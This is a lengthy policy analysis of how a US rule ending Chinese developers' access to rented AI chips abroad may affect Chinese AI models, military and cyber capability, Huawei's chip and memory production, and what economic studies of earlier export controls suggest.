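An efficient method increases what each chip can do, so the number of chips still matters. If a new design lets DeepSeek train the same model with half the computing power, a company with 100,000 chips can still do twice as much as one with 50,000, and losing half its chips still halves what a company can do. When DeepSeek publishes the method, American developers can use it on many more chips.

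Efficiency could offset a loss of computing power only if the shortage led engineers to find improvements they would otherwise have missed. They would need to use computing power 22% more efficiently than planned to make up for an 18% loss, and twice as efficiently to make up for a 50% loss. At Moonshot's reported rate of improvement, those gains equal about two and a half months and nine months of extra progress, respectively. Some extra progress seems likely, since engineers work on whatever holds them back. But finding improvements takes experiments, which also need computing power, and nobody has measured how much of Chinese efficiency comes from scarcity.

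Moonshot's choices suggest that efficient methods make larger models more attractive, and that chips still matter. Kimi K3 saves a great deal of computing by using only 16 of its 896 specialised parts, or experts, for each piece of text. Moonshot could have kept the model small, but it used the savings to help build one with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as K2.

Efficient models help companies serve more people. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. But CAISI based its comparison on the prices developers charge, so a company that sells below cost can look more efficient than it is.

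### What open weights change

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model for foreign users. This replaces some of the computing power that the rule removes, but it doesn't give the developer more chips for training.

Open weights may also reduce duplicated work inside China, because a company that adapts Kimi K3 doesn't need to pretrain a large model itself. If five Chinese developers now train similar models, they could lose a good deal of computing power with little effect on China's best models, provided that some stopped competing and used the others' work. Beijing could encourage this, but China would lose some of the competition that has made its developers good, and there is no sign yet that the leading companies want to stop competing.

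DW links China's emphasis on open, "good enough" models to US chip controls. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it to Beijing's policy as well as constraints on the industry. So Chinese developers might have released many of these models even with plenty of chips.

### Learning from American models

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is the most plausible substitute for Chinese computing power. The American company has already done the heavy computation needed to find a good answer, and the Chinese developer can reuse that answer repeatedly.

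Training on a US model's answers can take little data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. A weaker model would have needed far more attempts to generate and check that many good answers from scratch.

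But Alibaba had already pretrained the model on an enormous amount of text, and the distilled answers replaced none of that training. Reuters concludes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Distillation mainly saves computing on synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This fits Mowshowitz's view that K3 is closer to the American frontier in later training than in pretraining, although a shortage of large clusters would produce the same pattern.

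People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in the answer they gave. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much worse Chinese models would be without it.

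Z.ai and Moonshot offer better evidence of what happens when access gets harder, because both have had trouble since OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards. Z.ai's model fell behind schedule. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot began to distil those companies' models instead. So restricting distillation can delay a major model, but one American company can't stop it while other companies' models remain available.

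A developer that can no longer copy answers has to find them with its own chips, and the chip rule leaves it with fewer. Restricting both copying and chips should therefore slow Chinese AI by more than the two separate delays added together. The rule's own effect is also harder to measure because the safeguards against copying tightened in the same months, so lost chips don't account for the whole delay of GLM-5.5.

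### Military use

Many military systems need little computing power. A drone that recognises vehicles uses a small model on a small chip, and its makers can train that model on a modest cluster inside China. A national shortage of AI chips would hardly affect it. Large models matter more for intelligence analysis, planning and hacking, but running one for these purposes takes far fewer chips than training it. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s. With some working space, a copy could run on about 40 H100s, around 0.001% of the computing power that IFP counts inside China.

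The Chinese military also has little reason to run secret work in a Malaysian data centre where American agencies might watch it. Ending rentals would affect the military mainly by delaying the commercial models it can adopt.

Such a delay could matter most in hacking, where evaluators have also measured the gap most carefully. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. K3 completed a simulated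 attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at hacking. American companies try to stop their models from giving out working attacks, so Chinese developers have less to copy. Z.ai still closed much of the gap quickly. In August it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

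In September an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites this as a reason to stop assuming that Chinese models are six months behind in such areas. By the report's own dates, though, the Chinese model came five months after the American one. That is a short delay, but software companies can fix many flaws in five months if they have the stronger model first.

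A few months' delay would do less to hinder attackers who don't need the best model. The committee describes breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

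## Estimating whether denial speeds up Chinese chipmaking

Cutting off rented chips will probably add little to China's output of AI chips before 2028. Chinese chipmakers were already selling all the good chips they could make while Chinese companies could still rent abroad, and they are short of memory. Extra orders could raise output more after 2028, and could improve the software for Chinese chips before then.

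### From a lost rental to an extra chip

In the long term, denial could speed up Chinese chipmaking by leading companies that lose rented Nvidia chips to order Chinese ones. Chipmakers and their suppliers would then use the revenue and fault reports from those orders to improve the chips and software and to expand production.

The direct effect on output is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{extra output} = L \times d \times s.$$

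*L* is the computing power that companies lose, *d* is the share of that loss they try to replace with Chinese chips, and *s* is the share of those orders that leads to extra production instead of higher prices or longer queues. The middle estimate of foreign renting in 2027 was 1.9 million H100 equivalents. With the leaks assumed earlier, the November rule removes about half of that, or 970,000. If companies try to replace half of what they lose with Chinese chips, and a tenth of those orders leads to extra production, output rises by about 50,000 H100 equivalents. Both shares are guesses, but the evidence on the rest of the chain is relevant to one or the other.

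Even if both shares were 100%, the extra chips would only replace what China had lost. For denial to leave China with more computing power than before, the orders have to set off further growth. They might lower costs, or persuade suppliers to build factories that go on to serve other customers. A common rule of thumb for learning in manufacturing is that the cost per unit falls by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles, which is roughly what happened with solar panels. If denial raised the cumulative production of Chinese AI chips by 10%, costs would fall by

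$$1 - 1.1^{\log_2 0.8} \approx 3\%.$$

That is a small effect. Denial would strengthen China in the long term only if it increased production by much more than this, or led to progress that depends less on production volume, such as better software.

### Who is ordering Chinese chips

China's largest technology companies plan to buy more Chinese chips. According to *阿里腾讯百度齐交底，国产AI芯片不藏了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), Alibaba expects its own chip subsidiary, T-Head, to supply the great majority of the AI chips it adds in 2027 and 2028. Alibaba will prioritize T-Head's best chips for training its next Qwen models and buy other Chinese brands to serve users. Tencent's Martin Lau told investors that in the long run every Chinese company would depend on domestic supply. The article also puts the domestic share of chip purchasing budgets at 46%, up from 30%.

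The rule can't have caused most of these plans, even though they became public in the same month. Designing an AI chip and getting it into production usually takes years, and T-Head plans to mass-produce its next one, the V900, in the first quarter of 2027, so Alibaba must have started that work long before November 2026. Earlier controls and the threat of this one may well have encouraged it, but their effects belong in the baseline.

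Market share is a poor measure of how much Chinese chipmakers are growing, because it can rise simply when foreign companies sell fewer chips in China. CSIS cites a projection that Chinese chipmakers will have 50% of the country's AI chip market in 2026, 中金在线's *AI芯片行业* (2026) puts their share above 60%, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports an even higher forecast. But according to 中金在线, the market researcher IDC counted 991,000 accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, about 26% fewer than a year earlier. In a market that shrank that much, Chinese companies could have gone from 44% to about 60% without selling any more chips.

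Chip counts have a similar problem. CSIS reports that Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which are supposedly comparable to Nvidia's H20. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's rated computing power, so if that comparison holds, 100,000 of Alibaba's chips would equal about 15,000 H100s.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly double the 800,000 it made in 2025. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number. Judged by their specifications, these chips equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output for the year equals about 23 million H100s.

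The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked next to the processor. An AI chip spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, and HBM moves data far faster than ordinary memory. Huawei's products each depend on a different source of memory. In the table, the chip counts come from Epoch AI, and the H100 equivalents are calculated from Epoch AI's total and the chips' ratings.

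| Ascend chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Huawei can't repeat what the second line describes. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American restrictions took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. Many of the processors in the 910C were foreign too. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Taiwan's TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's rapid growth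 so far therefore tells us less than it seems to about what Chinese factories can do.

Forecasts for 2027 vary by a factor of almost three. McGuire's middle case assumed one million Huawei chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, and his deliberately aggressive case assumed twice as many in each year. The table converts both cases using the ratings above.

| Forecast of Huawei's output | 2026 (H100 equivalents) | 2027 (H100 equivalents) |
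|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 650,000 | 1,000,000 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 1,300,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 880,000 | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 350,000 |

Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support about a million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, and the 350,000 figure assumes steady growth until then. If Huawei also made as many 950PRs in 2027 as in 2026, its total would be about 730,000, which is less than this year's. A reasonable range for Huawei in 2027 is therefore 0.7 to 2 million, with a middle value of 1 million. If other Chinese companies keep their one-fifth share of production, the national total would be 0.9 to 2.5 million.

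Huawei has announced a faster schedule for new designs. Its rotating chairman, David Wang, said in September that the Ascend 960DT would come out in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, 2026, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*). The 960DT, the training version, is three quarters ahead of the previous plan (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Huawei made this change two months before the November rule. An early launch also adds little computing power if there isn't enough memory for the processors.

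Both Epoch AI and McGuire mainly compare Huawei with Nvidia, and conclude that Huawei won't catch up this decade. That is convincing, but whether denial backfires in the long term depends on how much of Huawei's output would not exist without the cut-off. A million H100 equivalents would be only about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028, but as much as the November rule might take away from China in 2027.

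### Memory, processors and packaging

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI uses estimates that the number of wafers (silicon discs that are each cut into many chips) CXMT starts for HBM each month will rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei has to share this supply with Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other chip designers.

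Smuggled memory fills some of the gap. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM, and that smugglers use Hong Kong and decoy processors to get it into China. Extra demand for Ascends could draw in more smuggled memory, so output isn't completely fixed even in the short run. But smuggling would have to become enormous to raise output much. For Huawei to get ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM in 2028, smugglers would have to bring in more than $40 billion worth, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

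Processors seem to be less scarce than memory. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. But without EUV machines SMIC can't make its chips much denser. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. More factories of this kind would give Huawei more chips without making each one much better.

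Yield, the share of dies that work, limits how many processors SMIC gets from those wafers. If defects fall at random, a die of area *A* escapes them with probability

$$Y = e^{-AD},$$

where *D* is the average number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these work, the same factory would get a yield of only 12% on a die of 800 square millimetres. The two dies in an Ascend 910C measure about 665 square millimetres each, which implies a yield of 18%. Huawei shrank them to about 400 for the Ascend 950, which implies 35%. Counting the extra dies that fit on each wafer, SMIC would get 3.3 times as many working ones. Each new chip is weaker, but a wafer still provides about twice as much computing power.

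McGuire took the weaker chip as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling. It may be, but a company with a low yield and scarce memory could sensibly choose the smaller design anyway. Extra orders could help raise the yield, because engineers find the causes of defects partly by running more wafers.

The last step is packaging, in which a factory joins processors and memory into a finished chip. Huawei plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, mostly by putting more silicon into each package, so a single fault will ruin more silicon and cost more. Spending can increase capacity more in packaging than in other steps, because Chinese packaging companies have decades of experience and American rules don't restrict most of the machines that bond dies together. Besi, a Dutch company that makes these machines, got 45% of its sales from China at the end of 2025, up from about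 27% in the first half of that year.

### When orders raise prices instead of output

Extra orders produce extra chips only if a lack of customers is what limits production. If factories are already making all they can, buyers bid up the price instead. Economists measure this with elasticities, the percentage changes in quantity that follow a 1% change in price. If demand at any given price rises by *g* percent, then output rises by

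$$g \times \frac{e_s}{e_s + e_d}$$

percent, where *e*ₛ is the elasticity of supply and *e*_d that of demand, taken as a positive number. Suppose lost rentals raise demand for Chinese chips by 20% and *e*_d is 1. If memory is so short that *e*ₛ is only 0.1, output rises by less than 2% and prices by 18%. If suppliers can expand easily and *e*ₛ is 2, output rises by 13% and prices by 7%.

In 2026 China looked much more like the first case. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that buyers had taken all the 910Cs and that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200s. According to Peddie, Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand. Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad at the time, but if they had all wanted Ascends instead, Huawei would have had no more to sell.

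Prices rose quickly that summer. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) cites sources who say that Huawei's asking price for the 950DT rose 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Price increases alone wouldn't prove that orders exceeded capacity, because Huawei would have passed on some of the rising cost of memory anyway. But the chipmakers were also rationing. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller company, doubled its planned deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips for the year, and diverted some that it had intended to use itself. This gave ByteDance more computing power without increasing China's total.

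Extra revenue also does less to speed up Chinese chipmaking than it seems to. HBM on the grey market usually costs several times what buyers outside China pay, so much of the extra money goes to smugglers and brokers instead of Chinese engineers. Huawei isn't obviously short of money either. It expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

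High prices also give customers a reason to keep looking for Nvidia chips. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, and found that the B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. At the price Reuters reports, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

Over several years, demand could affect output by changing what CXMT builds. CXMT makes both ordinary memory and HBM, and it can easily sell both because memory is scarce worldwide. About 9% of its memory wafers go into HBM in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the share could exceed 30% by 2030. If ByteDance and Alibaba promised to buy Ascends for years, and Huawei in turn promised to buy HBM, CXMT might shift wafers to HBM sooner. This seems the most plausible way for a rental ban to increase the number of Chinese chips, but it would take time because CXMT has to install and tune the production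 lines first.

With domestic chips at a third of China's supply, offsetting the crossover model's 18% loss would require them to provide 54% more computing power than they otherwise would. If HBM still limited chip production in 2028, CXMT would need to start roughly 154,000 HBM wafers a month instead of 100,000. By 2030, memory may no longer be the limit. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year. Losing customers to foreign data centres might then hold Huawei back, although it did not in 2026.

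### What Beijing would have done anyway

Denial may do little to speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term, because Beijing was already forcing companies to buy Chinese chips. Public funds have put an estimated $150 billion into the industry since 2014, according to CSIS. In 2024 the government reportedly ordered telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. It has since discouraged companies from buying American AI chips "unless absolutely necessary", and reportedly plans to cap imports. If companies have to buy from Huawei whatever Washington does, denial adds few orders.

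McGuire argued in December 2025 that Beijing had almost certainly refused Nvidia's H20s as a bargaining tactic, because China needed the computing power and wanted permission to buy better chips. Washington then offered the H200, which is about six times as powerful, but Beijing still did not let companies buy it the following spring. Its behaviour now looks more like a real preference for domestic chips, though it may have been holding out for an even better offer.

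The reply is that Beijing's pressure had not worked very well until American controls put private companies at risk of losing their foreign suppliers. CSIS notes that for decades Chinese companies resisted official requests to buy Chinese chips because foreign ones were better. Beijing wanted domestic suppliers to meet 70% of China's demand for chips of all kinds by 2025, but they met about 30%. Chinese toolmakers had only 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

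This is persuasive about what companies want, but less so about what they can get. Beijing tightened its own requirements in the same years, so the controls don't account for all of the change, and the toolmakers' gains probably came mostly from machines for older kinds of chip. There is also a limit to how much demand further controls can add. Before 2022 Chinese chipmakers lacked willing buyers, and the controls helped to supply them. By 2026 buyers were queuing. A further cut-off could make them more desperate, but the chipmakers no longer lacked willing customers.

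Allen's example of solar cells, whose manufacturing equipment the United States never restricted, also suggests that China can build a dominant industry without being denied anything. Chinese manufacturers could buy foreign production lines, and in the early years they sold much of their output to subsidised customers in Europe. Chinese makers of AI chips also have plenty of demand, but they can't buy the best machines or enough memory. The solar case is therefore a reason to expect strong Chinese growth in the baseline wherever equipment is available, and to think that controls on equipment matter more than controls on the finished product. But denial might have sped up the solar industry too, and solar cells are far simpler to make than AI chips.

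The objection about Beijing is weakest for rented chips. The government has restricted imports of Nvidia chips, but it has evidently tolerated large rentals in Malaysia and elsewhere. A Chinese company that Beijing had discouraged from buying H200s could still train on stronger chips abroad. By ending those rentals, Washington cuts off access that Beijing had allowed, whereas a new ban on H200 sales would have changed little.

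### Whether renters buy fewer Ascends

Nobody seems to have measured whether a company that trains on Nvidia chips abroad buys fewer Chinese chips at home. ByteDance is one of the largest renters of Nvidia chips abroad and also a major buyer of Chinese chips. Reuters names Huawei as ByteDance's largest Chinese supplier, followed by Cambricon and Iluvatar. So renting doesn't stop a company from buying Chinese chips, but ByteDance might have bought more without its foreign data centres.

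The answer probably differs between training and serving users. For training, a rented Nvidia chip is a substitute for an Ascend. But when a company trains abroad and serves its users from China, as many do, renting Nvidia chips can increase its demand for Chinese ones, because a better model attracts more users and the company needs more chips at home to serve them. Tencent says it already serves its models reliably on a fairly small number of Chinese chips. IDC expects serving users to make up more than 70% of Chinese demand for AI computing by 2027, according to 虎嗅网, and Chinese chips for this work cost 30% to 60% less than Nvidia's.

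Cutting off training could therefore reduce some orders for Chinese chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its cloud business might grow by only 30% to 45% next year because of export controls and uncertain supply, and that growth could return to more than 50% in 2028, when domestic chips become plentiful. A cloud business that grows more slowly has less revenue to spend on chips. This effect is easy to miss if we count every lost rental as a possible sale for Huawei, as in the long-term argument.

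### Software

Software is the strongest part of the case that denial helps Chinese chips, because programmers can improve it without more HBM. Epoch AI reports that one program for serving models produced almost five times as much output per chip as another on the same Nvidia hardware.

Chinese developers have long depended on Nvidia's software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. Huawei offers CANN as an alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia.

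CUDA became good partly because leading developers pushed Nvidia's chips to their limits and Nvidia fixed the problems they found. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, and may be more willing than American ones to share details of their designs. But when a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia for a training run, Huawei learns nothing from it. Ending these rentals would probably lead developers to do more of their difficult training on Huawei's chips.

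A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that an Ascend 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100. Based on its specifications, it should reach about 79%. If better software closed that gap for all Chinese chips, each would do about a third more useful work. If domestic chips made up a third of China's rated computing power, the usable total would then rise by about 9%, half of the 18% loss in the crossover model. This is close to the most that better software could add, because hardware differences must explain some of the gap.

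Much of this improvement will happen without a rental ban. Huawei has published the code for many parts of CANN, and it designed the 950 to support the way CUDA programs organise their work, which earlier Ascend chips could not do. Companies that serve users on Chinese chips already have to adapt their models to them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to train them too. Alibaba has begun training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips, but other companies may not be able to do the same, since few own a chip designer whose engineers can help.

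So renting ties companies to Nvidia mainly for training. How much a cut-off would speed up CANN depends on what developers do when a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips fails. DeepSeek could go back to Nvidia, but a developer with no Nvidia chips would have to work with Huawei's engineers to find the fault. That would delay its own model but improve the software for the next company that trains on Ascends.

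## Reading the causal studies of earlier export controls

The November rule is too recent for its effect on Chinese chipmaking to be measured, but economists have studied earlier US controls. Most studies of innovation find that Chinese companies did more research after they lost access to American goods. Studies of company accounts and trade find large losses for some companies and a lot of buying from other countries. No study measures induced output, the additional units of a controlled product that Chinese factories made because of the controls, so the results are only indirect evidence of it.

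### How difference-in-differences works

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much companies affected by a policy changed with how much similar, unaffected companies changed. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Patents per company per year | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that lost American goods | 10 | 18 |
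| Companies that did not | 8 | 12 |

The companies that lost American goods gained 8 patents a year. The others gained 4 without any control, so the estimated effect is

$$(18 - 10) - (12 - 8) = 4.$$

This is right only if both groups would have gained the same amount without the control. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups gained similar amounts in earlier years. The check is useful, but it can't detect a subsidy that started in the same year as the control and favoured one group.

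The comparison companies may also react to the control. If they did more research because they feared future controls, and would otherwise have filed only 10 patents, the true effect is 6 and the study's estimate is too low. Estimates of lost revenue are often too high, because when a company loses customers to unaffected rivals in the comparison group, the rivals' gain makes the company's loss look larger than it was.

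Percentage effects depend on the base. Four extra patents are 40% of the 10 that the affected companies filed before the export control, but 29% of the 14 they would have filed without it.

### The 2007 rule that left out 18 products

The best natural experiment comes from a June 2007 US rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters needed a licence to send these goods to China if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would use them for military purposes. BIS's draft covered 77 product categories, but after public comments it dropped 18 and kept 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported goods in any of the 59 controlled categories with those that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped ones, using customs, research and patent data for about 10,000 companies between 2000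 and 2013.

| Outcome after 2007 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| *Companies that had imported controlled goods* | |
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| *Chinese suppliers of controlled goods* | |
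| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +361% |

The fall in imports is surprisingly large for a rule about military users. Many American exporters could not tell which Chinese customers had military ties, so they stopped selling to all of them. The banks that froze data centre loans in November 2026 reacted similarly.

The 361% increase is the result most relevant to Huawei, because Huawei would supply companies that lose rented Nvidia chips. The increase is less striking in absolute terms, at about 0.07 patent applications per supplier per year, from an implied starting level of about 0.02. If no supplier filed more than one application a year, the share filing a related patent rose from about one in 50 before the rule to about one in 11 after it. Across the 1,321 affected suppliers in the sample, that is roughly 90 extra applications a year. The study found no significant rise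 in the suppliers' R&D spending or in their other patents.

The way the study identified suppliers may also exaggerate the effect. Its tax records of who sold to whom begin in 2014, seven years after the rule, and it assumed that the same links had existed all along. But a company that learned to make a controlled product after 2007 was more likely to have customers for it in 2014, so the sample may contain too many successful innovators.

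The results for importers are stronger. The two groups followed similar trends before 2007, and the rise in patents also appears when the study counts only granted patents. But when the study matched each importer of controlled goods with a similar company, the increases in patents remained statistically significant while the increase in R&D spending did not. With a third method, which required complete data for every year and so used a much smaller sample, only some of the increases were significant.

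BIS also chose the 18 categories deliberately, considering how useful each product was to the military, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. Electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, was the largest group among the products it kept, while the products it dropped were mostly other machinery and optical or surgical instruments. CSIS traced China's goal of semiconductor self-sufficiency to a 2006 plan, the year before the rule. If that plan helped electronics companies more than instrument makers, the study's estimate of the rule's effect includes some of the plan's effect. Still, most of the response came from private companies, which is some evidence against a purely state-led explanation.

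The study shows that losing foreign goods can make Chinese companies do more research, but not that they succeeded in replacing the goods. Patents are a poor measure of whether they did, since a company can patent a better memory stack years before it can make a million of them. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation lasted or raised productivity.

### What happens to a company on the Entity List

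The Entity List gives researchers many more cases, because BIS has added Chinese companies to it in many different years. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared companies on the list with similar ones that BIS had not added, or had not added yet. They estimate that being added reduced a company's revenue by 58% on average, its assets by 36% and its workforce by 33%. They found no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a company can pay its debts. The companies on the list shrank but mostly did not look close to bankruptcy. Revenue fell in every industry, soonest among electronics and computer companies.

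Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese names on the list had enough data. Each company had to report at least three years of accounts after BIS listed it, so the sample leaves out any that soon collapsed. It also leaves out companies that stopped publishing accounts because they no longer borrowed from foreign lenders, and some of those may have been doing well with state money. The sample is a poor guide to the largest chipmakers. The average company had about 640 employees before BIS listed it, so unless the researchers capped extreme values, none can have been nearly as large as Huawei.

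BIS also has reasons for listing a company, and it might pick one that is growing fast on military orders or one already in trouble over sanctions. The study compares companies of similar size in the same industries, but it can't match them on what BIS knew. Some of the lost revenue probably went to unlisted Chinese competitors, in which case China as a whole lost less than the listed companies did.

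Researchers disagree about how listing affects innovation. Albertson and colleagues cite four recent papers that find more patents or more research after listing. *China US Decoupling* finds that listed companies' patents fall in both number and quality, as measured by citations. Part of the disagreement may come from where researchers count patents. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that Chinese applications to the American patent office fell by 9% to 40% in fields under US restrictions, relative to Chinese applications elsewhere. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40%, while Chinese companies' applications at home did not fall significantly. Some Chinese companies may have given up on the American market and stopped filing there while continuing their research. Others may have produced less because they lost American research partners.

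These results apply unevenly to a cut-off of rented chips. Huawei would lose nothing, because it has been on the Entity List since 2019 and doesn't depend on rented Nvidia chips. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot would lose computing power, so the estimated fall in revenue points to a risk for the customers of Chinese chipmakers. If those customers shrink, they will buy fewer chips of every kind, including Chinese ones. But the 58% estimate is far too high for them, because a company on the Entity List can lose almost all American technology, while ByteDance would lose only one source of computing power.

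### How buyers and sellers find new partners

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied both the American suppliers and the Chinese customers whose trade US export controls cut off. They used a commercial supply-chain database to find American companies that sold to Chinese targets of the controls, and compared them with American companies that sold to other Chinese customers.

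American suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% when BIS announced a control on one of their customers. This cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and all 156 suppliers about $130 billion. Their revenue later fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, and they did not find enough new customers over the next three years to make up for the Chinese ones. Most of these estimates leave out 17 of the 156 cases, in which the first listing of a customer did not produce the supplier's largest fall in share price. This tilts the sample towards suppliers that a control hurt. The researchers report that including those cases makes the results noisier without changing their direction.

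American suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that BIS had not targeted. They ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships than comparable companies did. Cloud providers may likewise refuse Chinese customers that the November rule would allow. Chinese developers would then lose more access than the rule requires.

The Chinese targets adapted faster. They formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue rose at the non-American companies that already supplied them. This supports the first step of the long-term story, in which lost access sends orders to Chinese companies. But the database counts relationships, so a new Chinese supplier counts as much as the American one it replaces, even if its product is worse or it delivers a tenth of the quantity. Chinese AI developers already have relationships with Huawei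 and Cambricon but can't get enough chips, and that shortage can't be measured with this data.

### Trade in chips and chipmaking machines

Only one of these studies, *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), focuses on semiconductors. This working paper from the European Commission's research centre uses monthly trade data for 32 types of product from January 2017 to August 2024. It tests whether exports of controlled products to China changed after each of four rounds of US controls between 2020 and 2023, relative to exports of the same products to other countries and exports of uncontrolled chip-related products to China.

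American exports of controlled chips to China fell by 21% to 36%. After the United States restricted chipmaking machines, its own exports of them to China did not change significantly, but Chinese factories bought many more from its allies. Other producers' exports rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year, with the European Union's more than doubling and Japan's rising by 65%.

China was already subsidising its chip industry, and the triple comparison can't fully separate the effect of those subsidies from the effect of the controls. If Beijing paid factories to buy the same kinds of machines that Washington restricted, the two effects would look identical in the data. The paper tests this by allowing Chinese demand for broader groups of products to change every month, and the estimated increase falls from 66% to 37%. Some of the remaining increase may be orders that would otherwise have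 come later, because Japan and the Netherlands announced their own restrictions in 2023 and Chinese factories had good reason to buy machines while they could.

Even so, AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that China has several hundred deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older kind than EUV, and that they will almost certainly be able to print millions of advanced dies in 2026. Working lithography machines are much better evidence of future production than patents are.

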